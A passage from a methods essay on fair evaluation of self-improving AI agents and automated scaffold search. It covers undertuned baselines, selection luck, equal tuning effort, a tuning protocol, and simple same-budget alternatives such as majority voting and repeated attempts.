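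Recent papers still report the older finding, though. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that random search often matches or beats more structured methods at a fixed budget. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and an evolutionary method each won three of six tasks in the same search space. The choice of space mattered far more than the choice of search method. On the CIFARTile task, random search had an error of 11.28% after 160 trials in a well-structured space and 69.10% after 1,000 trials in another.

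Papers also still copy baseline results from earlier work. *LM-Searcher* (2025), for example, takes its random-search result from a 2022 paper. This is less harmful than in metric learning because the benchmark's precomputed accuracies are the same for everyone, but the search budget used for the copied result can still differ.

### How a weak number becomes the standard

Metric learning shows the whole mechanism, and the other three cases show parts of it. A team works on its new method for months, and every failed version is also a round of tuning. The team then runs the old method a few times, perhaps with default settings, and accurately reports a low score. The next team copies that score, since a rerun would take time and earn little credit. After several papers the number looks well established because it appears in so many tables, although they all copied it from the same few runs.

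Nobody has to act dishonestly for this to happen. The size of the resulting error is easy to write down. If E is an error, with lower values better, then

E(old, lightly tuned) − E(new) = [E(old, well tuned) − E(new)] + [E(old, lightly tuned) − E(old, well tuned)].

The left-hand side is the published lead. The first bracket on the right is the new method's lead over a well-tuned baseline, and the second is what the baseline lost through neglect. For the best new method on MovieLens 10M and the Bayesian baseline, the figures are

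0.0563 = −0.0001 + 0.0564.

The whole lead was missing work on the baseline.

These four cases probably overstate how often this happens. A researcher who re-tunes a baseline and finds the published ranking intact has little to publish, so dramatic reversals are overrepresented in the literature. The cases show that the error can be as large as the reported progress, but not how often it occurs.

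### Where the analogy with agents holds

Researchers who work on agents often copy published scores too. Xia and colleagues did so when they compared their system with earlier self-improving systems on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The team behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a rival system, had produced the scores for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, just as rival teams had produced the MovieLens baselines. SICA's score is still from its shortened run, although Xia and colleagues list its cost as "infinite loop".

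Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between systems that use language models to search for programs. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, cite failures in interpretability and reinforcement learning as a warning to researchers who build such systems. They ran a published system, ShinkaEvolve, on a geometry problem with two prompts. It found the best known result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the problem. If two teams compare their systems using different prompts, part of the difference in results may come from the hints, much as part of the difference in metric learning came from ResNet50.

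Gideoni and colleagues found a similar result about search spaces. On one mathematical problem, ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods all improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem by hand, all three reached 0.3482. For agents, the equivalent of the search space includes whatever researchers put into the starting agent and the instructions for changing it, such as the tie-breaking function that was already present but unused in the first version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Gideoni and colleagues also found that automatically designed scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote on competition mathematics.

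### Where the analogy breaks

In the older fields, a well-tuned baseline stayed well tuned. Someone who reran the LSTM in 2019 could expect roughly its 2017 score, because the data and the design were the same. But an agent's score depends on a language model that the scaffold's designer doesn't control. In mini-SWE-agent, replacing GPT-5 mini with Gemini 3 Pro raises the score by about three times the largest gain that Xia and colleagues report on the full benchmark. A copied agent score can therefore be misleading even if the original researchers made no mistakes. Metric learning had a mild form of this problem when researchers switched pretrained networks, but anyone could still download the old network, whereas companies withdraw commercial language models.

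Agents can also cost more to evaluate than the models in these earlier studies. Li and Talwalkar spent several months and tens of thousands of dollars on all their experiments, and they could test an architecture on Penn Treebank in nine minutes. Melis and colleagues gave one LSTM 1,500 trials. At Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, that many trials would cost $525,000, about 24 times as much as the whole Darwin Gödel Machine run. Cost is a weaker objection to tuning baselines that use cheap models. At $18 for all 500 tasks with GPT-5 mini, 1,500 full evaluations would cost $27,000. Rendle and colleagues' eight trials also suggest that someone who knows a method well needs far fewer than 1,500.

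Agent researchers already save money with something close to early stopping. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes staged testing much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in which only the best two agents go on to the full benchmark. Researchers could use the same stages to tune a hand-designed agent. The risk is that early tests may rank the candidates wrongly, as Li and Talwalkar found with short training runs. Of four DARTS networks, the one with the lowest error after 100 rounds of training had the highest after 600.

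The biggest difference from these earlier fields is that a scaffold has no fixed list of settings. Melis and colleagues tuned six or seven numbers, each within a known range, so it was clear what equal tuning meant. A scaffold consists of prompts, tools and control code that a developer can rewrite in any way, and Xia and colleagues call the design space infinite. An automatic tuner of the older kind can adjust a step limit or the number of attempts, but it can't invent string replacement. The older fields had a little of this problem too, since nobody had listed data shuffling among the settings for MovieLens. For agents, such unlisted choices make up most of the design, so two scaffolds given the same number of trials get equal tuning effort only if whoever proposes the changes is equally able and informed in both cases.

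## Giving hand-designed baselines equal tuning effort

A scaffold has no fixed list of settings, so tuning effort is easier to count. It has four parts: the number of variants tried, the number of task attempts used to score them, the feedback available between attempts (scores alone, or also logs and test results), and the rule for picking the final variant. A baseline gets equal tuning effort if all four match what the new method got.

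The table applies this count to the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench and to its reference agent, OpenHands.

| Part of the effort | Darwin Gödel Machine | OpenHands in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 80 | 1 |
| Task attempts | about 2,850, plus 140 for each agent promoted to 200 tasks | apparently no new ones |
| Feedback | scores, logs and the official tests of failed tasks | none |
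| Rule for picking the winner | highest score in the archive | the one published entry |

The developers of OpenHands had put considerable work into their agent before they submitted it, but nobody counted that work.

Unequal effort can decide a comparison by itself. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measures two kinds of unequal effort in its own flawed comparison. Orcetra, a program that searches for a good prediction model for a table of data, won on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established programs, AutoGluon and FLAML, with a nominal budget of 60 seconds. But Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score, while its rivals used the test data once. It also checked the clock only before starting a candidate, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, against 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML.

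Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran part of the collection. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what one of three equally good programs would get. The selection rule accounted for 4.8 points of the drop and unequal computing time for most of the rest.

### Settings a researcher can tune

A researcher can tune most hand-designed agents without rewriting their code. Published results suggest that at least six settings matter.

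| Setting | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Prompt | GEPA, which rewrites only the system prompt, raised SWE-agent from 37.3% to 42.5% on SWE-bench Pro |
| Step limit | In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 kept solving tasks until around step 100, while GPT-5 models gained little after step 30 |
| Time limit | Most of Codex's 20-point lead over Terminus-2 with GPT-5.4 disappeared under longer limits |
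| Reasoning effort | DeepSeek V3.2 gained about ten points in mini-SWE-agent in a later run with high reasoning, though the scaffold's version may also have changed |
| Retries | The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent makes up to three attempts at a task before it submits |
| Tool descriptions | Anthropic's engineers put a lot of work into the wording for their two tools |

Time and cost limits are often part of the test conditions, and when they are, researchers should change them for every agent or for none. Even then, a tight limit can favor some agents over others, as SICA's five-minute limit suggests.

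Trying many values does not replace understanding the agent. Rendle and colleagues ask, for example, whether the best values for a small model also suit a larger one. This matters for agents because tuning on a cheap model saves a lot of money, but the step limits in the table suggest that the best value can differ between models.

### The luck of the best of eighty

Part of what a search gains from its many trials is luck. Suppose a run produces 80 variants that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 45%, and scores each of them once on 60 tasks. The standard error of a score is

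√(0.45 × 0.55 / 60) = 0.064, or 6.4 points.

The largest of 80 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.43 on average. The expected best score is therefore

45 + 2.43 × 6.4 ≈ 61%.

The run would return an agent with a reported 61%, although no variant has a true rate above 45%. If the researchers ran a hand-designed agent with the same true rate once, it would score 45% on average. The paper would then report a 16-point lead for one of two equally good agents.

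The luck grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of tasks.

| Equally good variants | Largest draw, in standard errors | Expected best on 60 tasks | Expected best on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 51.6% | 48.6% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 56.4% | 51.2% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 60.6% | 53.5% |

Many texts replace the second column with √(2 ln K), where K is the number of variants. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this shortcut holds only for large K. It gives 1.67 for four variants, where the correct value is 1.03, and 2.96 for 80.

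Even with the correct constant, 61% is an upper bound if all the variants attempt the same 60 tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every variant's score, so it doesn't help any one of them stand out. The gain from picking the highest score comes only from errors that differ between variants. These are smaller, because many tasks are so easy or so hard for a given model that the outcome hardly varies. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times, 15 of 32 test scenarios passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied.

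A measured flip rate shows how much smaller the luck can be. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail across two identical runs. A task with success probability p changes outcome with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is half the flip rate, or 0.0575. The calculation above used 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. With the smaller value, the standard error on 60 tasks is 3.1 points and the expected best of 80 variants is

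45 + 2.43 × 3.1 ≈ 52.5%.

That figure assumes that all the variants have the same chance of success on each task. Real variants differ in which tasks suit them, even if their overall success rates are equal, so the expected best score would lie between 52.5% and 61%.

Other measurements also show the independent formula overshooting, by widely varying amounts. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a standard deviation between repeated runs of 0.87 points for one agent on 200 tasks, where the formula gives about 3. For another agent on 100 tasks, it was 4.00 points, where the formula gives up to 5. Zhang and Zhao logged every candidate's test score and found that picking the best inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the √(2 ln K) shortcut predicts. Their candidates were ordinary prediction models, whose errors on shared data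 overlap heavily, so luck probably inflates scores more when the candidates are agents.

### What a fresh evaluation does to the winner

Running the winner again on new tasks removes this luck. In the example, the variant that scored 61% would average 45% on 60 new tasks. A rerun on the old tasks would remove only the luck of the individual run, because an agent that happens to suit those tasks would keep that advantage.

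Luck inflates the result even when there are few candidates. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), the program evaluated two candidate scaffolds per round. Three accepted scaffolds scored 31.6%, 32.7% and 32.3% when the program chose them, but 28.2%, 28.8% and 30.5% when the researchers measured them again. Each drop is larger than picking the higher-scoring of two equally good scaffolds would cause if scores vary by 2.3 points, the paper's figure for a single run. The acceptance rule adds to the inflation because the program keeps a candidate only if it also beats the current scaffold.

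Hu and Tang studied the same effect over whole runs. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions and banking queries into categories and for solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. They measured held-out accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions. The final instruction's selection score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. Prompt optimisers that other researchers use as baselines had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gain by as much as 26 points.

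Checking on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a fresh evaluation also has to be large. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 question attempts for a final score, after they re-evaluated automatically found scaffolds ten times and saw their validation scores drop.

The staged testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it, because the 200-task score includes the first 60 tasks. In the example with 80 equal variants, the winner of the first stage would score 0.3 × 61 + 0.7 × 45 ≈ 50% over all 200 tasks, five points above its true rate. Those five points are an upper bound, and they are small compared with the run's 30-point gain but large compared with the one-point gap between the discovered agent and OpenHands, whose score was not the best of many trials.

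### Hints in the prompt

People put some effort into a system before any trial begins. For example, Gideoni and colleagues tested two prompts for ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii.

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this task gives the best known sum, 2.635. It also suggests varying the circles' sizes, placing larger ones near the centre and some circles in the corners, and using a particular family of optimisation routines. The plain prompt describes the problem and includes a checking function but gives no advice. Gideoni and colleagues kept everything else the same, including the program the search starts from.

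The expert prompt succeeded in all three of its runs and the other prompt in one of three, but that is only six runs. If the prompts made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three expert runs would succeed by chance one time in five. It is still plausible that the expert prompt helps, since its advice removes part of the search.

Giving the expert prompt to every method did not solve the problem. Gideoni and colleagues gave it to two simpler methods, and both scored lower than with the plain prompt. Sampling programs independently scored 2.626 instead of 2.632, and showing the model a few earlier programs scored 2.621 instead of 2.636. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice by watching their own system fail, so it corrects mistakes that other methods don't make. If so, equal effort for a second method would mean writing advice for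 that method's mistakes.

In the same paper, Gideoni and colleagues also tuned an established system, ShinkaEvolve. With its default settings, it could not compete with their two simple methods on a $20 budget, so they limited how long its models reason before answering, showed them fewer earlier programs at a time and increased the number of separate populations. If they had run only the defaults, their simple methods would have appeared to win by more.

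### A language model as the tuner

The main practical obstacle to equal effort is that few researchers want to spend weeks on a rival's method. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model do the work. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles that introduced deep-learning methods in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. The tasks ranged from predicting how well a substance dissolves to predicting where a protein sits in a cell.

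Claude Opus 5 received the training data, the inputs of the test cases and a description of the task. It then wrote one script, which could run once for at most 30 minutes on four processors, without a graphics card, internet access or pretrained models. The researchers kept the test answers outside its environment and repeated each task five times. They scored each attempt by how much of the published advance it recovered:

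strength = (baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor).

A trivial predictor might, for example, always give the average of the training data. A strength of 1 means the new baseline matches the published deep-learning method.

The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the median attempt equalled or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, mostly because of ordinary programming errors. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

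Average scores rose slightly with more compute, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On nine tasks, at a higher reasoning setting, a single attempt averaged 0.88, the best of five attempts 0.90, ten rounds of revision 0.92 and five hours of revision 0.96. The longer runs could also read task descriptions that often included the published score. In the main experiment, choosing among the repeats by the model's own validation score gave an average of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the median repeat and 0.93 for the best one. The validation score is therefore good enough for choosing among repeats, though it was higher than the test score in two thirds of the attempts.

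The result has several limits:

- Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published scores and did not rerun the deep-learning methods, which might also improve with more work.
- The task descriptions stated the score to beat in at least 23 of the 36 cases, and the model may have met the data or the articles in training.
- They tested one model, and only on studies with public data.
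- The baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 working scripts used a neural-network library.

A prediction script is also much easier to improve than an agent, because it trains in minutes and its score hardly depends on a commercial model that may change. The study does show that a competent first attempt at a baseline now takes half an hour of machine time, so the labour involved no longer justifies omitting one. It is still unclear whether a language model can tune a hand-designed agent equally well, and Self-Harness and Meta-Harness often failed to improve the complete agents they started from.

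If the tuner may rewrite the agent's code, tuning becomes a search from a strong starting agent, and the result is a second discovered agent. To keep the baseline hand-designed, the researchers have to limit the tuner to the settings in the table above.

### The argument for equal effort and the replies to it

The argument has three premises:

1. A search raises an agent's score partly through its trials, feedback and selection, whichever method proposes the changes.
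2. A hand-designed agent would also score higher after similar trials, feedback and selection.
3. The claim that a discovered agent beats a hand-designed one is about the agents, and not about how much work each received on this benchmark.

If all three hold, a gap between a heavily tuned agent and an untuned one does not support the claim.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's controls support the first premise. Even when the starting agent wrote every modification, the score rose to 39.0%.

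Most of the disagreement concerns the second premise. Re-tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first and brought the contrastive loss level with its successors on bird photographs, but those results come from other fields. Among agents, GEPA's prompt rewriting and HarnessLens both improved complete hand-designed agents by several points, while other methods gained nothing. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved it. A good hand-designed agent may therefore gain little from tuning, which would make the untuned comparison nearly fair, but researchers can't know this without tuning the agent.

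Whether the third premise holds depends on the claim. A programmer choosing between two installed agents will use both with default settings, so the untuned baseline is the right comparison for them. Even then, the discovered agent should be scored on tasks that were not used to select it.

Critics can reply that equal effort is undefined because human hours and search steps have no common unit. An engineer may learn more from ten logs than a program learns from a thousand scores. Money is the nearest thing to a common unit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, which would pay for 220 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. But an engineer with five or six weeks to spend on OpenHands would probably redesign parts of it, and the comparison would then be between two new agents.

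The reply shows that total effort, past and present, cannot be made exactly equal. Researchers can still account for the variants, attempts, feedback and selection rule they use during the comparison. Earlier work is hard to measure on both sides, since the designers of a search also spend unrecorded months on its prompts and discarded versions.

A second reply is that the hand-designed agent has already been tuned, and Zhang and colleagues cite aider's supposed year of work on Polyglot. But that work aimed at the leaderboard's pass@2, while they scored pass@1. Tuning for one scoring rule may not carry over to another, just as the LSTM settings for one text collection did badly on the next.

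But the reply is easy to test. If aider's developers had already found the best settings, a few dozen trials under the new rule will find nothing better, and the researchers can report that. The heavily tuned Recurrent Highway Network likewise gained much less from re-tuning than the LSTM, which had been tuned less.

### A protocol for one reference agent

The following procedure tunes one hand-designed agent for comparison with one found by search. Its numbers suit a benchmark of 500 tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, and a search that scored about 40 working variants. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, for example, produced 80 agents, about 41 of which could still edit code.

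1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the model version, the limits that apply to every agent, and a cut-off date for the reference agent's version. Split the tasks at random into 60 for tuning, 140 for confirmation and 300 for the final test. The self-improvement run must use the same split and never touch the 300.
2. **Reproduce the published score.** Run the agent with its default settings under its developers' conditions, as a check on the set-up.
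3. **Match the feedback.** Give the tuner, whether an engineer or a language model, the same information as the model that proposes changes in the search. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that means scores, logs and official tests for the 60 tuning tasks. If the tuner is a language model, use the same one.
4. **List the settings and their ranges before the first trial.** If the best value turns out to lie at the edge of a range, extend the range and record the change.
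5. **Score 40 variants on the 60 tuning tasks, once each.** Include the default settings as one of the 40.
6. **Confirm the best.** Run the eight best variants and the default on the 140 confirmation tasks, and pick the highest score on those tasks alone. If no variant beats the default, keep the default.
7. **Run the final test.** Run the default reference, the tuned reference and the discovered agent on the 300 unused tasks, five times each. Publish the three averages with confidence intervals, and the scores of all 40 variants.

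The two-stage selection in steps 5 and 6 follows Gideoni and colleagues, who re-evaluate the best fifth of their candidates and estimate that this costs half as much as scoring all of them on a larger set. A more elaborate acceptance rule seems unnecessary, because over whole runs the stricter rules Hu and Tang tried did not beat simply keeping any candidate that scored better.

The five repeats follow the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). One run is too few to detect small differences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of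 all 500 tasks. The final test here has a third as many attempts per agent as that, so it should detect differences of about 3.5 points.

Tuning takes 3,660 task attempts and the final test takes 4,500. With GPT-5 mini in mini-SWE-agent, at $18 for 500 tasks, both would cost about $300 in total. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of $350 for 60 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the tuning alone would cost about $21,000, nearly as much as their search. Equal effort means spending about as much on tuning the baseline as on the search, which roughly doubles the cost. A team with an expensive model might therefore run the final test only once per agent, for about $5,000, and claim only large differences.

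The difference in score between the tuned and default baselines shows how much of the discovered agent's lead came from leaving the baseline untuned. If the agent beats the default baseline by 8 points and the tuned one by 2, tuning alone closes three quarters of the lead, and the remaining 2 points are too small a difference for this test to confirm.

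## Simple alternatives given the same budget

Researchers can also compare the discovered agent with a trivial method given the same money or model calls as the search. Unlike a hand-designed agent, tuned or not, this baseline involves almost no design work. If it scores as high as the discovered agent, extra computation is enough to explain the gain.

Four trivial methods are common:

- In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts.
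- With repeated attempts, the agent does the whole task several times, and either the model or a set of tests picks one result.
- In refinement, the agent sees a summary of its last attempt and tries again.
- In random sampling, the model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the one with the best score.

Voting works when the model's wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. A vote over ten answers is then right about 96% of the time, because two correct answers are enough to win. If all its wrong answers are identical, the vote is right only 27% of the time, compared with 40% for asking once.

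Matching the budget takes some care because a search uses compute once to find an agent, and that agent then uses compute on every task it attempts. Voting among several answers needs no search but multiplies the compute used on each task. Most experiments match only the search compute or only the compute per task.

### Random programs against evolutionary search

ShinkaEvolve keeps an archive of programs and has language models improve the promising ones. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods, random sampling and sequential sampling. Sequential sampling has the model write 20 programs, then 20 more with three of the working programs in the prompt, and starts afresh after ten rounds. It picks the three at random, so neither method favours high-scoring programs until the final choice.

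The comparison used nine mathematical problems on which Google DeepMind had tested its closed system AlphaEvolve. Every method had a $20 budget and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2 problems | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 problems | 2 | 3 |

Random sampling matches or beats ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling does so on six. Counting ties the same way, ShinkaEvolve matches or beats random sampling on seven problems and sequential sampling on five. With only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, these results are evidence of rough parity rather than a win for the simple methods.

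Some of the simple methods' wins also mean little. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found an arrangement of 438 and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, but mathematicians already knew one of 592. The simple methods were faster because they run in parallel, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

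The pattern mostly held in other fields. On ten optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, but random sampling beat it on only two. Programs generated for the competitions almost never ran on the first try, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both simple methods.

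*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of too few runs. Its baseline always edits the best program found so far. The researchers added components one at a time until they had rebuilt two published systems, OpenEvolve and the search part of TTT-Discover, which gave them 30 variants. They tested these with four models on three mathematical problems, and gave every variant the same number of model calls within each of the 12 combinations. Each variant had five runs per combination, and the baseline had 30 or 100. The experiments used more than 3.1 million calls in total.

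No variant was significantly better than the baseline across the 12 combinations. The strongest one edits a random program from the whole history 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. It beat the baseline on most combinations in 91% of resampled comparisons, while the complete OpenEvolve recipe ranked lowest, at 3%. The strongest variant's p-value was 0.023, but it rose to 0.68 after correction for testing many variants. Five runs per variant are too few to rule out modest advantages, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that added complexity helps.

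Some variants did help on particular problems, so Gupta and colleagues started 12 variants and cut them to five, two and one at the quarter marks. This used the same budget as five full runs, since (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 5. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. Five runs of one randomly chosen variant averaged 82.49%, so picking an elaborate method at random was worse than using the simple baseline.

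### A majority vote on competition mathematics

Those systems search for programs that solve one mathematical problem. Gideoni and colleagues also compared methods that search for scaffolds, which is closer to what self-improving agents do. The scaffolds answered questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and could call the small model GPT-4.1 nano up to ten times per question.

ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling each produced a set of scaffolds. Random sampling tested 50, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and ADAS could make up to 90 evaluations. Each method kept the scaffold that scored highest on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts per question. Gideoni and colleagues then tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions. The hand-written alternative was a majority vote over five or ten answers.

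All the searched scaffolds did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% from one year to the next, while majority voting's fell by about 5%. The 2025 questions are probably harder, which would explain why both fell, but not why the searched scaffolds fell about twice as much.

Most of the rest was selection luck, since the scaffolds found by search also scored lower on the 2024 questions when Gideoni and colleagues measured them ten times instead of three. The apparent difference between the search methods disappeared too. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the randomly sampled one.

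Random sampling found a better scaffold when Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated its best candidates more carefully. That scaffold performed about as well as a vote over ten answers. Both were limited to ten calls per question, but the vote takes only a few lines of code and needs no search. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that ADAS's developers spent $300 on a search over about 50 scaffolds.

### Repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench

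Voting requires short answers that can match exactly. Two correct repairs to a program rarely have the same text, so the natural alternatives for coding agents are repeated attempts and refinement. Wang and colleagues compared both methods with scaffold evolution on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Each method got five attempts per task. The scaffold evolution tests used AHE, the system with a reported lead over Codex, without its initial step of collecting public advice about coding agents. AHE revises one scaffold for all tasks, so the tests also included a version that revises the scaffold separately for each task. Every method started from AHE's scaffold with a single shell tool. The figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each.

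| Method | Without tests: final answer correct | With tests: at least one of five attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | – |
| Repeated attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold evolved for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model judged its own five attempts and picked one. This beat the starting scaffold by 4.1 points, while the evolved scaffold scored 0.8 points below the starting one. The standard error of these differences is up to about 3 points, so the evolved scaffold may be no worse than the starting one. Wang and colleagues stress a larger drop with GPT-5.4, from 75.3% to 69.7%, but that is also close to what chance could produce. It is safer to conclude that evolution without test results produced no measurable gain and that repeated attempts probably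 helped a little.

In the right-hand column, the program makes five attempts and returns one that passes the tests, if any does. The same tests grade the answer, so they act as an oracle that always shows whether an answer is right. The 82.0% is therefore the starting agent's pass@5, and a user who has a bug but no tests for the correct fix can't select answers this way.

The column is still a fair test of evolution, because the evolving scaffold also received the test results and had five attempts. One attempt with each of five successive scaffolds solved 79.0% of the tasks, which is no better than five attempts with the first scaffold. In a single attempt, the evolved scaffold solved 69.7% and the starting one 67.6%. That gain is smaller than the difference between two experiments in which the starting scaffold with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% and 56.9%.

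Matching attempts on the benchmark's own tasks ignores an advantage of scaffold evolution. Its search costs 5 × 89 = 445 attempts, after which each of N new tasks takes one attempt, while the other method takes five attempts every time. Evolution is therefore cheaper when

445 + N < 5N, or N > 111,

leaving aside the cost of the edits. A company with thousands of tasks might prefer an evolved scaffold even if repeated attempts scored slightly higher.

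This argument depends on a gain that carries over to new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found none. They evolved the scaffold on 45 tasks, chose a version using ten others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt in 68. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a true gain of five points.

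It also had only five rounds, while AHE's developers ran ten and included the step that Wang and colleagues turned off. The result therefore applies to a short search without outside advice. The starting scaffold was also strong, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

### Games where a changing scaffold helps

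Wang and colleagues then looked for tasks with more room for a scaffold to help. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games in which the agent has to work out the rules and goals by playing. Agents score higher if they finish levels in few actions compared with people. The researchers used the 25 public games and allowed 2,000 actions.

Both methods started from VISTA, a strong visual scaffold for these games, with its memory-building part turned off. One method refined its play while the scaffold stayed fixed, and the other could also write new instructions, tools and notes for itself during the game.

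| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, fixed scaffold | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Original VISTA, evolving memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Evolving the whole scaffold | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Evolving the whole scaffold raised the score by about 80% with both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The evolving agent scored higher on 19 of the 25 games with Opus and on 18 with Terra. The agents wrote tools that compared screens or recorded routes. On one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

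However, the 80% figure depends on the starting agent. Wang and colleagues call their starting scaffolds well engineered, but VISTA without its memory is weaker than the version its developers built. The full method still improves on that original version by a large margin, 31% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 47% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

On EdgeBench, a benchmark whose tasks include long computer games, the starting scaffolds were two complete commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex. The evolving scaffold scored 54.7 against 48.3 for refinement when it started from Claude Code, and 49.8 against 45.9 when it started from Codex, an average improvement of about 11%. The comparison covers five games with two runs each, and the evolving scaffold did worse on three of the ten pairs of game and model.

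Neither experiment included repeated independent attempts, which was the best simple method on Terminal-Bench without tests. The evolved scaffolds were also used for only a single game, so, as with Live-SWE-agent, the gain doesn't show that the agent will do better on its next task.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

A simple alternative can explain part of a gain and leave the rest. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measure how much by building two extra agents. One is the starting agent with as much computation per task as the discovered agent uses, for example through repeated attempts. The other is the discovered agent with any tricks specific to the benchmark removed. If S is the score on the search set, then

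- T = S(starting agent, extra computation) − S(starting agent)
- O = S(discovered agent) − S(discovered agent, tricks removed)
- G = S(discovered agent, tricks removed) − S(starting agent, extra computation)

and gain = T + O + G. T is the part that more computation can buy, O is overfitting, and G is the remainder, which may be a general improvement. A language model looks for the tricks and proposes how to disable them, and a person checks its proposals. Some tricks will escape it, so O is a lower bound and G an upper bound.

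In one of their runs on SWE-bench Verified, which used Qwen3-4B, the discovered agent solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the starting agent. Three of the 13 (23%, counted as O) came from a rule that warned the model to shorten any patch above a certain size, because the correct patches in the search set tended to be short. Another three (23%, counted as T) came from extra model calls, since the starting agent also solved three more tasks when it had three attempts instead of two. The remaining seven (54%, counted as G) came from other changes, such as a warning when an edit had not changed any file.

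Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search system. The search systems were Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of these combinations.

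Those averages depend heavily on the benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 cases are on ALFWorld, the household simulation, or LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions in research-level mathematics. Overfitting accounts for an average of 85% of the gain in those 13 cases and 3% in the other eight, so the overall average of 54% is not a good estimate of how much of a typical paper's gain is overfitting.

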